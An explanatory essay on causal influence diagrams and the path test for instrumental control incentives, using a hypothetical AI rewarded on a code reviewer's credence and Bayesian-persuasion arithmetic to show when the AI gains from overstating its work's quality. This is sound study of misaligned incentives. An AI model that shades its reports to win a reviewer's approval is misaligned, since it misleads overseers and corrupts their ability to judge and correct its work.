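# Why graphical incentive criteria in causal influence diagrams ignore how humans update their beliefs

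## Diagrams that include a human's belief

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem. Its nodes stand for the variables in the problem, and its arrows show how one variable can affect another. Two special kinds of node mark what the decision-maker chooses and what it is trying to maximise. People traditionally used an older form, called simply an influence diagram, to make better choices. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses causal influence diagrams to represent a machine learning system trained to optimise an objective, and to work out which parts of its surroundings the system would gain by influencing.

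An AI's environment includes human beliefs. An AI that reports to a supervisor changes the supervisor's beliefs in the ordinary course of its work, and if its reward depends on those beliefs, it may have reason to push them in a particular direction. A causal influence diagram can represent the supervisor's belief as a node, and a graphical criterion uses only the diagram's arrows to determine whether the AI could have an incentive to control that node. The result is the same whether the supervisor weighs evidence perfectly, believes anything, or never changes her mind. This seems like a defect, since an AI can gain little by trying to persuade the last of these supervisors. Whether it is a defect depends on exactly what the criterion detects, which in turn depends on what the diagram includes and leaves out.

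### Nodes, arrows and policies

*Causality: A Brief Introduction* (Hammond, Everitt and colleagues) explains the parts of a causal influence diagram with the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn. Whether he turns the sprinkler on is a decision node. How green the grass gets is a utility node, a number he wants as high as possible. Rain is neither, so it is an ordinary node (also called a "chance node" or "structure node" in the literature). Arrows run from the rain and from the sprinkler to the grass. Another arrow runs from the rain to the sprinkler, and because it ends at a decision, it means that Mr Jones knows whether it is raining when he chooses. Arrows never form a loop, so nothing affects itself, and in the 2021 definition no arrow leaves a utility node.

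Mr Jones chooses a policy, which is a rule that assigns a decision, possibly a random one, to everything he might observe beforehand. The policy, the chance of rain and the way grass responds to water together determine how green the lawn will be on average. That average is the policy's expected utility, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher one. If a diagram has several utility nodes, the agent maximises their sum. Several policies can be optimal at once. Mr Jones should run the sprinkler whenever it is dry, but what he does in the rain makes no difference, so "always on" ties with "on only when dry".

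The arrows must be causal, which requires more than matching the correlations. A causal arrow describes the effect of an intervention, in which someone sets a variable from outside. Turning the sprinkler on today changes tomorrow's grass, but making the grass green tomorrow by some other means does not change whether the sprinkler ran today. Observational data cannot establish this direction, because the joint probabilities of sprinkler and grass factor equally well as P(sprinkler) · P(grass | sprinkler) and as P(grass) · P(sprinkler | grass). Without the causal graph, nobody could tell which factor to replace to predict what happens when a neighbour switches the sprinkler on. An incentive to control something depends on what would happen if the agent acted differently, so a diagram of correlations alone is not enough to identify one.

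### The diagram and its models

A diagram contains no numbers, so an arrow from rain to grass doesn't show how much the grass depends on rain, or even whether rain helps or harms it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the graph, which gives only the structure of an interaction, from a model, which adds the values each variable can take and their conditional probabilities. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) replaces these probabilities with functions and calls the result a structural causal influence model, or SCIM (pronounced "skim").

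A model in this sense has four parts:

- the diagram itself, with a finite set of possible values for every node;
- for each node, an exogenous variable, which stands for all the factors that nobody has drawn;
- for each node other than the decision, a function that takes the values of the node's parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and of its exogenous variable, and returns the value of the node;
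- a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, under which they are independent of one another.

All randomness in the model comes from the exogenous variables. Once their values are fixed, every node except the decision is determined by its parents. Because the exogenous variables must be independent, a hidden factor that affects two variables needs its own node. The decision node has no function because the agent chooses it. A policy supplies that function, which gives every variable a probability distribution and the policy an expected utility.

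The diagram specifies only which inputs the function at a node may use, namely the node's parents and its exogenous variable. It can be any function of those inputs, including a constant one. Carey and colleagues use the example of a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online, which affects students' test results both directly and through attendance. The same diagram is compatible with a model in which the recording empties the lecture hall and results fall sharply, one in which attendance holds up and the recording helps students revise, and one in which attendance does not change because the university takes a register.

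So an arrow from A to B means that B may depend directly on A, but need not, and a missing arrow means that it does not. Hammond and colleagues, writing for a general audience, give arrows a stronger meaning: A does influence B under at least one setting of the other variables. The theorem behind the test for incentives uses the 2021 definition, which does not require this influence.

### An AI that reports to a reviewer

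Suppose an AI reports on a piece of work, such as a batch of code, to a human reviewer, and its reward depends on how good the reviewer then believes the work to be. A causal influence diagram can represent this with five nodes.

| Node | Kind | What it stands for | Arrows come in from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | ordinary | the true quality of the work | nothing |
| D | decision | the reporting rule | nothing |
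| S | ordinary | the report that the reviewer receives | Q and D |
| B | ordinary | the reviewer's credence that the work is good | S and D |
| U | utility | the AI's reward | B |

The decision D is a rule for reporting rather than a single report, such as "report *good* only when the work is good" or "report *good* whatever happens". The AI chooses the rule before it knows the quality of this piece of work, so no arrow runs from Q to D. A policy here is a choice of reporting rule, possibly made at random. The report S is the result of applying the chosen rule to the actual quality, so arrows run from Q and D to S.

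The belief node B is the reviewer's credence, or degree of belief, that the work is good, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means she is certain. She reads the report, so there is an arrow from S to B. She may also know something about the rule behind the report, from documentation or from testing the system, so there is an arrow from D to B. A report of *good* should raise her credence less if the AI would have reported *good* regardless of the work's quality.

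The missing arrows matter just as much. No arrow runs from Q to B, so the reviewer never inspects the code herself and learns about its quality only from the report. No arrow runs from Q to U, so the AI is rewarded for the reviewer's impression of the code rather than its actual quality. There is also no arrow from D or S directly to U, so the AI's choice affects its reward only through the reviewer's belief.

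This example shows that a diagram can have the right probabilities and still misrepresent what causes the reward. Suppose the report and the rule fully determine the credence. Then they also determine the reward, so one could replace the arrow from B to U with arrows from S and D to U and get exactly the same probabilities under every policy. In the redrawn diagram, the belief would have no effect on the reward. But if someone hypnotised the reviewer into certainty, the reward would change even though the code would be no better, so the arrow from B to U belongs there. Everitt and colleagues make the same point in an appendix with a pair of diagrams that agree on all the probabilities, only one of which correctly represents the agent's incentives. They add that both diagrams are acceptable under weaker notions of causality in the older literature.

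Giving a state of mind its own node is fairly common. In one of the two running examples in *Agent Incentives*, a recommender system's posts shape a user's opinions, which have their own node and affect what the user clicks on. Cognitive scientists have done something similar when modelling how people understand one another. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) describes a network in which an agent has an internal belief state that depends on its perception of the world and affects its actions. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) instead uses a definition on which an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. Belief in that sense is a pattern in behaviour and needs no node. But the graphical test applies to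 nodes, so it can show whether an AI would want to control a belief only if the belief is a node.

### The update rule is the function at B

Any model of the reviewer diagram has to include a function at B, which is the reviewer's update rule. The function takes in a report, a reporting rule and anything else that affects the reviewer that day, such as tiredness or mood, and returns a credence. Her intelligence, suspicions and blind spots all shape this function. The arrows into B determine only which inputs the function takes.

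A reviewer who follows Bayes' rule starts with a prior credence *p* that the work is good and, when a report arrives, considers how probable that report would have been if the work were good and how probable if it were bad. She weights the two probabilities by *p* and 1 − *p*, and her new credence is the share of the total that comes from the good case. For a report *s* under a reporting rule *d*, leaving out tiredness and mood, her function is

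f(s, d) = p · P(s | good, d) / [ p · P(s | good, d) + (1 − p) · P(s | bad, d) ]

The right-hand side includes *d* because the probability of a report given the quality depends on the rule that produced it, and this dependence is why the diagram has an arrow from D to B. Hammond and colleagues give a small example of the same dependence. In one version of their story, the sprinkler runs whenever it is not raining and never when it is, so an observer who sees it running over green grass lowers the probability of rain from 30 per cent to 0. The observer could not make this inference without knowing how Mr Jones uses his sprinkler.

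A credulous reviewer does the same calculation but always assumes that the AI follows an honest rule, *d₀*. Her update rule is f(s, d₀), so the AI's actual rule affects her belief only through the report it produces. A third reviewer ignores both the report and what she knows about the AI. Her update rule always returns *p*, so it is a constant function and neither arrow into B represents an actual influence.

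None of these functions uses any input other than S and D, so each gives a model that is compatible with the diagram. The rest of the model can stay the same for every reviewer, including the distribution of quality, the reports, and the reward for each credence. A diagram without arrows into B would also fit the third reviewer, but someone who draws the diagram before knowing who the reviewer will be needs the arrows, because most people respond to what they read.

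The diagram is the same whether the human updates by Bayes' rule or by any other function it allows. With *m* possible reports, *n* possible reporting rules and *k* possible credences, there are kᵐⁿ deterministic update rules. If the *k* credences include those that Bayes' rule yields, then for a given prior only one of these update rules is Bayesian, or a handful are if some reports are impossible under some reporting rules, because Bayes' rule doesn't specify what to believe after an impossible report. The others depart from Bayes' rule, some slightly and some absurdly.

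People tend to know the arrows long before they know the function. Everitt and colleagues point out that causal relationships often follow directly from how designers build an agent and its objective. The designers of the reporting system decide what the reviewer sees and what the reward depends on. It is much harder to find out how she will revise her opinion, and the next reviewer may do it differently. Carey (2024) notes in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that the structure of the graph alone is often enough to rule out an incentive. Roughly, the AI has an incentive to control B if its expected reward depends on what its decision does through B. Everitt, Fox and colleagues check for this kind of incentive by looking for a directed path from the agent's decision to its utility that passes through the variable in question. This check uses only the arrows, so it can be done before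 anyone chooses the function at B.

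## The path test for incentives and what its proof shows

### The incentive in a single model

A decision can affect utility along several routes, so an exact definition of an incentive to control a variable has to isolate the part of the effect that runs through that variable. Carey and colleagues show how to do this with the lecturer who may put a lecture online. Suppose, with invented figures, that test results average 60 if she doesn't. A recording would add five points by helping students revise but take away three by reducing attendance. The model has separate functions for attendance and results, so it also determines what would happen under combinations of recording and attendance that the lecturer could never bring about herself.

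| | Attendance as if the lecture were offline | Attendance as if the lecture were online |
|---|---|---|
| Lecture offline | 60 | 57 |
| Lecture online | 65 | 62 |

The 57 and the 65 are nested counterfactuals, in which one hypothetical sits inside another. For a variable X and an alternative decision *d*, anyone with the full model can compute one in two runs:

1. Set the decision to *d*, run the model, and note the value that X takes. Call it X_d.
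2. Run the model again with the decision that the policy makes, but hold X at X_d. Call the resulting utility U(X_d).

Both runs use the same values of the exogenous variables, so the same students fall ill in each. In the second run, everything that the decision affects by other routes keeps the value it had under the policy, so any difference between U(X_d) and the actual utility U must come through X. Statisticians call the average of this difference a natural indirect effect.

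Everitt and colleagues build their definition on this comparison. Let *o* stand for what the agent has observed before deciding, which they call the decision context. There is an instrumental control incentive on X in context *o* if, for every optimal policy,

E[ U(X_d) | o ] ≠ E[ U | o ]

where both averages assume that the agent follows that policy. The condition covers every optimal policy because of ties. If one of several equally good policies had no effect on utility through X, the agent could reach the maximum with nothing riding on X.

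The 2021 definition does not state whether the inequality must hold for every *d* in the formula or only for some. It must mean some *d*, because otherwise no variable in any model would have the incentive. A model with finitely many values always has a deterministic optimal policy, and if *d* is the decision that policy already makes, the two runs are identical and the two sides are equal. Carey and colleagues' 2020 definition explicitly requires that, for every optimal policy, there is a context with positive probability and an alternative decision *d* for which the two sides differ. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, an extended version of the 2021 paper that forms chapter 3 of Carey's thesis, extends the definition to sets of variables but also leaves *d* open, so it needs the same reading.

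The 2021 definition also requires a single context in which the inequality holds for all optimal policies, whereas the 2020 definition lets each optimal policy have its own context. This difference doesn't matter as long as the context can occur, because what a policy does in one context has no effect on expected utility in another. If every context had some optimal policy for which the two sides of the inequality were equal, combining those policies context by context would give a single optimal policy with equality in every context, so there would be no incentive under the 2020 definition either.

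The definition simplifies in the reviewer diagram because the AI has no observations and affects its reward only through the reviewer's credence B. Holding her credence at the value it would have under rule *d* gives the same reward as choosing *d*. The AI therefore has an instrumental control incentive on her credence exactly when at least one reporting rule gives a lower average reward than the best one.

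### An inequality without a sign

The definition requires the two sides to differ, but either can be larger. The lecturer's best choice is to post the recording, which gives an average of 62. If attendance had stayed where it would have been without the recording, the average would have been 65. Since 65 differs from 62, she has an instrumental control incentive on attendance, even though the drop in attendance lowers her students' marks and she accepts it only for the sake of the recording.

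So an instrumental control incentive on a variable means that the decision's effect through that variable changes expected utility, even if the agent gains nothing from the change. Where the decision affects utility only through X, as with the reviewer's credence, the change can only be a loss, because U(X_d) is then the utility of choosing *d*, and no *d* has higher expected utility than the optimal decision.

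Intent is closer to what people usually mean by trying to influence something, and Carey defines it separately. The thesis gives two definitions, and the lecturer does not intend to influence attendance under either. The first requires that keeping the lecture offline would do at least as well as posting it if attendance fell in both cases, but keeping it offline would yield 57 and posting it 62. The second requires that posting it would do no better than keeping it offline if attendance stayed at its offline level, but posting it would yield 65 and keeping it offline 60.

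### Soundness: no path, no incentive

Calculating whether a particular model has the incentive requires every function in it. A diagram, by contrast, admits an instrumental control incentive on X if at least one model compatible with it has that incentive in at least one context. Everitt and colleagues prove in their Theorem 18 that a diagram with a single decision admits this incentive if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision, through X, to a utility node. "Only if" is the soundness half and "if" is the completeness half.

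To prove soundness, suppose the diagram has no directed path from D through X to a utility node. Then at least one of two directed paths must be missing, the one from D to X or the one from X to a utility node, because together they would form a path through X.

Suppose first that no directed path leads from D to X. Then the decision cannot change X, which can be shown by working down the diagram from the nodes without parents. A node that is not downstream of D has no parent downstream of D, so its function receives the same inputs and returns the same value whatever the decision is. X_d is therefore the value that X has anyway, and holding X there changes nothing. In the reviewer diagram this is true of Q, the quality of the code, which the AI cannot alter by choosing how to report on it.

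If D does reach X but no directed path leads from X to a utility node, the same reasoning applies starting from X. Every utility node receives the same inputs whatever value X is held at. For example, the reviewer might write a note of her opinion for the files, with nobody's reward depending on it. This adds a node to the diagram with an arrow from B and no arrow out. The AI's reporting rule may well determine what the note contains, perhaps under every optimal policy, but this is a side effect, and there is no instrumental control incentive on the note.

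In both cases U(X_d) equals U for every setting of the exogenous variables, so the averages are equal too. The argument holds for any model of the diagram and any policy, optimal or not, because it uses only the fact of which inputs each function takes. So if the path through B is missing, no update rule can create the incentive, however gullible the reviewer is.

### Completeness: a model in which every node copies

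Now suppose that the diagram does have a path from D through X to a utility node. To prove completeness, one has to produce a single model of the diagram that has the incentive, and Everitt and colleagues choose about the simplest one possible. Call the nodes along the path Z₀, Z₁, …, Zₙ, where Z₀ is the decision, Zₙ is the utility node and X is somewhere on the way. Every variable takes the value 0 or 1. The functions are:

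- each node Zᵢ after the decision copies the value of Zᵢ₋₁;
- every node off the path is always 0.

The exogenous variables can have any distribution, since no function depends on them. Every variable the agent observes is 0, because a node upstream of the decision cannot also be on a path leading out of it.

In this model the nodes on the path copy the agent's choice, so the utility at the end equals D. Any other utility nodes stay at 0. The only optimal policy is to choose 1, which gives an expected utility of 1. With *d* = 0 as the alternative, the nodes up to X copy the 0 in the first run. In the second run the agent chooses 1 as usual, but X is held at 0 and the nodes after it copy that 0 to the end of the path. Expected utility is 0 instead of 1, so the model has the incentive.

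The reviewer diagram has two paths through B, and the construction works with either. This example uses the longer one, which runs from the reporting rule D through the report S and the credence B to the reward U. D = 1 is the rule "always report *good*", and D = 0 is the rule "always report *bad*". A report of *good* counts as 1 and a report of *bad* as 0. Quality is off the path, so the work is always bad.

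| | Q | D | S | B | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens under the optimal policy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First run, with the decision set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second run, with the credence held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The reviewer in this model believes whatever the AI reports. She becomes certain that bad code is good because of a report the AI would have sent whether the code was good or bad. A reviewer who started with an open mind, knew the reporting rule and updated by Bayes' rule would keep her prior credence under either reporting rule, because neither makes the report depend on the code.

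The shorter path, from D to B to U, gives an even stranger reviewer. The report is off this path, so it is always *bad*, and she ignores it and bases her credence directly on which rule the AI chose. Real reviewers are unlikely to behave in either way, but the proof requires only one function at B whose inputs are all allowed by the arrows.

### Why the update rule never enters

The two halves together give:

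there is a directed path from D through X to a utility node **if and only if** some model of the diagram has an instrumental control incentive on X.

The update rule appears on neither side. The left side covers only the graph's arrows. On the right, "some model" ranges over every combination of functions at the nodes, including every function at B. Specifying a Bayesian reviewer therefore doesn't change the path test's result, just as "some number is greater than ten" is still true even though three isn't greater than ten.

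The path test takes no account of how a person updates their beliefs because its proofs never require an actual person's update rule. The soundness half holds for every update rule. In the completeness half, whoever writes the proof chooses an update rule that makes the incentive easy to see. The same is true of the other functions in the model, so the test also takes no account of how the reward depends on the credence or how often the work is good.

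The supervisor who never changes her mind is therefore not a counterexample to the theorem. Her credence is the same under every reporting rule, so both sides of the inequality are equal and the AI has no incentive to control what she believes. The diagram still admits the incentive, because its arrows are also compatible with a model in which the supervisor is more pliable and the AI does have that incentive. The copying model does not show whether the incentive can arise within a narrower group of supervisors, such as Bayesian reviewers only.

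Carey defines a complete criterion as one that rules out an incentive whenever the graph alone makes this possible. Completeness doesn't mean that every path carries an incentive. Suppose a sharper test also looked only at the arrows but cleared B in the reviewer diagram. It would have to clear B in every model of that diagram, including the copying model, where the incentive is present, so it would be unsound. No test can separate the gullible reviewer from the immovable one using the arrows alone, so a better graphical test couldn't fix the path test's insensitivity to updating.

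### Three related tests

Everitt and colleagues prove theorems of the same form for three other concepts, including value of control. A variable has positive value of control if the agent would gain from being able to set it. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would therefore always gain from controlling whether its opponent resigns immediately, even if it has no way of making this happen. Everitt and colleagues needed a new definition, the instrumental control incentive, to exclude variables that the agent's decision cannot influence.

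Two of the tests use a reduced version of the diagram, which leaves out arrows from observations that cannot help the agent. An observation cannot help if it is *d-separated* from the utility nodes downstream of the decision, given the decision and the agent's other observations. This property of the graph guarantees that the observation adds no information about the utility for someone who already knows the decision and the other observations.

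| Concept | A model has it for X if | A diagram admits it for X if and only if |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information (Theorem 9) | the agent could get more expected utility by observing X before deciding | X, drawn as an observation, is not d-separated from the utility nodes downstream of the decision, given the decision and the other observations |
| Response incentive (Theorem 12) | under every optimal policy, some change to X would change the decision | the reduced diagram has a directed path from X to the decision |
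| Value of control (Theorem 16) | the agent could get more expected utility by choosing the function at X | the reduced diagram has a directed path from X to a utility node |
| Instrumental control incentive (Theorem 18) | under every optimal policy, some alternative decision would change expected utility through X | the diagram has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node |

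Value of information applies only to variables that are not downstream of the decision, since an agent can't observe the results of a choice before making it.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate response incentives with a hypothetical university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and their high school. In its diagram, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects her education and so her grade, while gender affects none of these. The reduced diagram loses the arrow from gender to the prediction but keeps the one from high school. This leaves a path from race through the school to the prediction, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race. But the same diagram is compatible with a model in which every school teaches equally well, and in that model the best predictor can ignore the school. The test for response incentives ignores the function that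 turns schooling into grades, just as the path test ignores the function that turns reports into beliefs.

The other completeness proofs also construct a convenient model. For response incentives, the agent earns utility by matching a hidden sign, +1 or −1, which its observations reveal only while X keeps its usual value. If someone sets X to 0, the agent loses this information, and any policy that was optimal must sometimes decide differently. The proofs need such a construction because showing that utility can depend on X isn't enough. The distribution of utility may vary with X while the expected utility that the agent can achieve stays the same. Everitt and colleagues find this gap in Nielsen and Jensen's attempted 1999 proof for value of information.

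Carey's thesis adds "if and only if" tests for intent and for side effects. Intent has the same path criterion as the instrumental control incentive, and the thesis again uses the copying model to prove completeness. An *impact incentive* on X exists when every optimal policy moves X by more than a set amount from its value under a baseline policy, whether or not this helps the agent. A diagram admits an impact incentive on X if and only if X and some utility node are both downstream of the decision. The note in the reviewer's file meets this condition, although no path leads from it to the reward.

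### Diagrams with more than one decision

Theorem 18 covers diagrams with a single decision. According to Everitt and colleagues, one decision is enough to model supervised learning, contextual bandits (problems in which a system sees some information, makes one choice and receives a reward), and the choice of an entire policy at once in a longer task. An analyst can also reduce several decisions to one by fixing how the agent will make the later ones.

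Without such a reduction, it is unclear what "the incentive" means, because what the agent can gain at one decision may depend on the others. Carey gives the example of a combination lock with the code 9, 9, where each of two decisions sets one digit. At the second decision, the agent has an incentive to control the second digit if the first is 9, but not if the first is 8, because the lock then stays shut whatever the agent does. Carey therefore defines four versions of a multi-decision incentive. They differ in whether the incentive must hold for all ways of making the other decisions or for just one, and in whether those ways include every policy or only the optimal ones.

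Soundness carries over to all four versions. Testing one decision means treating the others as ordinary nodes and looking for a path. If there is no path, the incentive is absent in every version, because an ordinary node can have any function of its inputs and a policy for another decision is such a function. Completeness carries over directly only to the weakest version, which requires the incentive to be present for at least one policy at the other decisions, however poor that policy is. A path in the lock's diagram shows that such a policy exists, but does not by itself show that the incentive remains when the agent makes its other decisions well.

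More is known about value of information. Van Merwijk and colleagues (2022), whose result Carey summarises, proved a complete criterion for *soluble* diagrams with several decisions. A diagram is soluble if its decisions can be ordered so that, at each one, the agent has access to everything from earlier decisions that would still be useful, even if it forgets the rest. One can then solve the problem backwards from the last decision. A diagram is insoluble if, for example, two decisions affect the same utility, neither is visible when the agent makes the other, and each would be useful to know. As of Carey's 2024 thesis, there was no complete criterion for insoluble diagrams. The thesis shows that, in many of the diagrams where the strongest existing criterion cannot rule out that an observation matters, the observation does matter in some model.

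The AI that reports to the reviewer makes only one decision, so both halves of Theorem 18 apply to its diagram as they stand.

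## One diagram, five ways of updating: a worked example

The completeness proof needs only one reviewer for whom the AI has the incentive, and the one it uses is very odd. Whether the AI has the incentive with a more ordinary reviewer depends on the model's functions and numbers. The numbers below come from the prosecutor and judge example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), with the AI as the prosecutor and the reviewer as the judge.

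### Two reporting rules and two rewards

Suppose that the work is good with probability 0.3 and that the AI has two reporting rules to choose from:

- rule 1 reports *good* when the work is good and *bad* when it is bad;
- rule 2 reports *good* for all good work and also for 3/7 of bad work.

Under rule 1 the AI sends a report of *good* 30 per cent of the time. Under rule 2 it does so with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and half of those reports are about bad work. A report of *bad* is true under either rule. The reviewer knows which rule the AI has chosen, though some of the reviewers below make no use of that knowledge. (A reviewer who has to guess the rule may need a different diagram.)

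The reward also needs a function, and this example uses two. Under the *credence reward*, the AI receives the reviewer's credence as its reward, so a credence of 0.65 gives a reward of 0.65. Under the *approval reward*, it receives 1 if her credence is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, as if she approved any work she thought at least as likely to be good as bad. Both functions are consistent with the arrow from the credence B to the reward U.

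With only two rules, the AI has an instrumental control incentive on her credence exactly when the rules differ in expected reward. The incentive is as large as that difference and is towards the rule with the higher expected reward.

### Five reviewers

The Bayesian reviewer uses the formula given earlier for Bayes' rule. Under rule 1 the report settles the matter, so her credence goes to 1 or to 0. Under rule 2, a report of *good* is certain if the work is good and has probability 3/7 if it is bad, so her credence after reading it is

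0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

A report of *bad* still takes her to 0.

The second reviewer neglects base rates. She understands what the report implies but forgets that good work is fairly rare, so she starts out treating good and bad as equally likely. After a report of *good* under rule 2, her credence is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 3/7) = 0.7. Under rule 1 her mistake makes no difference, because the reports are conclusive whatever she believed before.

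The credulous reviewer believes every report, as though the AI always followed rule 1. Another reviewer ignores reports and stays at 0.3. The last reviewer, who is conservative, works out the Bayesian answer and moves only halfway to it from 0.3. After a report of *good* she reaches 0.65 under rule 1 (halfway from 0.3 to 1) and 0.4 under rule 2 (halfway from 0.3 to 0.5). After a report of *bad* she falls to 0.15.

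| Reviewer | Rule 1, *good* | Rule 1, *bad* | Rule 2, *good* | Rule 2, *bad* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Neglects the base rate | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Credulous | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ignores reports | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Conservative | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.15 |

The expected credence reward is the average of the credences, each weighted by the probability of the report that produces it. The probabilities of *good* and *bad* are 0.3 and 0.7 under rule 1, and 0.6 and 0.4 under rule 2.

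| Credence reward | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.30 | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.30 | none |
| Neglects the base rate | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.30 | 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.42 | 0.12 towards rule 2 |
| Credulous | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.30 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60 | 0.30 towards rule 2 |
| Ignores reports | 0.30 | 0.30 | none |
| Conservative | 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.30 | 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.30 | none |

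The expected approval reward is the probability that her credence reaches 0.5.

| Approval reward | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | *good* gives 1, so 0.3 | *good* gives 0.5, so 0.6 | 0.3 towards rule 2 |
| Neglects the base rate | *good* gives 1, so 0.3 | *good* gives 0.7, so 0.6 | 0.3 towards rule 2 |
| Credulous | *good* gives 1, so 0.3 | *good* gives 1, so 0.6 | 0.3 towards rule 2 |
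| Ignores reports | never reaches 0.5, so 0 | never reaches 0.5, so 0 | none |
| Conservative | *good* gives 0.65, so 0.3 | *good* gives 0.4, so 0 | 0.3 towards rule 1 |

Ideal updating therefore removes the AI's incentive to overstate the quality of its work, but only if the AI receives the credence reward. Under the approval reward, overstating the quality to a Bayesian doubles the AI's expected reward, even though she knows exactly what the AI is doing and draws the correct conclusion from every report.

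The effect of bias also varies. Under the credence reward, base-rate neglect and credulity create an incentive that a Bayesian reviewer would not. Under the approval reward, the AI has an incentive with a Bayesian reviewer that disappears if the reviewer ignores the reports and reverses if she is conservative. The AI does best by telling the conservative reviewer the truth, because only a conclusive report moves her credence far enough for her to approve. The AI still has an instrumental control incentive on her credence, as large as its incentive to overstate quality to the credulous reviewer.

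All ten cases share one diagram, so the path test flags every one of them. The AI has the incentive in six.

### Why a Bayesian's average credence doesn't move

The 0.30 that appears twice in the Bayesian's row under the credence reward is no coincidence. It follows from the law of total expectation, according to which averaging a conditional probability over everything one might learn gives back the unconditional probability. For a reporting rule *d*, her average credence is

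Σₛ P(s | d) · P(good | s, d) = Σₛ P(good and s | d) = P(good | d) = P(good) = 0.3

The sum runs over the possible reports *s*. The first step multiplies the probability of each report by the credence it produces, which gives the probability that the work is good and she receives that report. The second step sums these probabilities. The third step holds because no arrow runs from the reporting rule to the quality of the work.

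The argument also holds for other sets of reports and other reporting rules. The AI could use a hundred grades, or describe the work in vague terms, and a Bayesian who knew the rule would still have an average credence of 0.3. Individual reports can change her credence a lot, and under rule 1 every report does, but the increases and decreases cancel out on average.

For this to hold, the reviewer has to use the rule that the AI actually follows. The credulous reviewer doesn't, so her average rises to 0.6 under rule 2. The reviewer's prior also has to match the true frequency of good work. The reviewer who neglects the base rate has exactly the credences of a Bayesian whose prior is 0.5, so in this model this flaw in reasoning and a mistaken prior give the same function at B. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, a working paper by de Clippel and Zhang (2020), uses the same equivalence to treat a Bayesian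 with a different prior as a kind of non-Bayesian.

The remaining condition is that the AI cannot change the quality. Suppose instead that one of its options was to fix faults before reporting, so that 40 per cent of the work turned out good. The diagram would need an arrow from D to Q, and a Bayesian who knew about the fixes would have an average credence of 0.4 under that option. With the credence reward, the AI would then have an incentive of 0.1 to control her credence, and it would get the extra reward by doing better work.

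The conservative reviewer isn't Bayesian, but her average credence also stays at 0.3, because her credence is always halfway between 0.3 and the Bayesian answer, which itself averages 0.3. A zero in the table for the credence reward therefore doesn't show that the reviewer is reasoning well, since the reviewer who ignores reports also gets a zero.

### Persuading a Bayesian

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge begins with a probability of guilt of 0.3 and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to order, and must report the outcome in full. If the investigation always uncovered the truth, the judge would convict 30 per cent of defendants. The prosecutor's best investigation raises this to 60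 per cent, even though the judge knows that 70 per cent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to secure convictions.

The fraction 3/7 is the largest share of bad work that the AI can report as *good* before she stops approving anything. If it reports *good* for a share *x* of bad work, a Bayesian who reads *good* has a credence of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x) that the work is good. This falls as *x* rises and reaches 0.5, the lowest credence at which she approves, when *x* = 3/7. The best rule therefore leaves her with a credence of exactly 0.5 when she reads *good*, and certain that the work is bad when she reads *bad*. If her credence after *good* were any higher, the AI could report *good* for more of the bad work and still get approval. If she had any doubt after *bad*, she would be rejecting some good work that the AI could have got approved by reporting it as *good*.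 Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more general versions of both properties.

No reporting rule can make her approve more than 60 per cent of the time. She has a credence of at least 0.5 whenever she approves, so if she approves with probability *q*, her average credence is at least 0.5*q*. Bayes' rule fixes that average at her prior, 0.3, so *q* is at most 0.6. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's terms, a distribution of credences is *Bayes plausible* if it averages to the prior. Every such distribution results from some reporting rule, so Bayes' rule constrains only the average, and the AI can choose how the credences spread around it.

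The shape of the reward determines whether the AI gains from the spread. If the reward is linear in her credence, only the average matters, so the AI cannot gain. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender does best by revealing everything if the reward curves upwards (is convex), and by revealing nothing if it curves downwards (is concave). Suppose that the AI receives the square of the Bayesian's credence. Rule 1 then gives an expected reward of 0.3 × 1² = 0.3 and rule 2 gives 0.6 × 0.5² = 0.15, so the AI has an incentive of 0.15 towards honest reporting. With the square root, rule 1 gives 0.3, rule 2 gives about 0.42, and a rule that always reported *good* would give about 0.55. The reviewer is the same ideal reasoner throughout, and the function at U determines whether the AI does best when she is well informed, partly informed or uninformed.

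These results assume that the sender commits to a way of producing information and cannot alter or hide the result. The reviewer diagram makes the same assumption, because the report follows mechanically from the quality of the work and the rule. A Bayesian would find an AI less credible if it could look at the work and then report whatever it liked. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender gains at least as much with commitment as in any other form of communication, so the 60 per cent is also a ceiling when the AI does not commit.

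### Persuading everyone else

*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) extends this method to every update rule under which the receiver's belief is a fixed distortion of the correct Bayesian one, regardless of what other reports she might have received. Under halfway conservatism, for example, her credence is 0.15 plus half the Bayesian credence. A sender who knows the distortion can plan for it by working out which Bayesian credence would produce the belief he wants.

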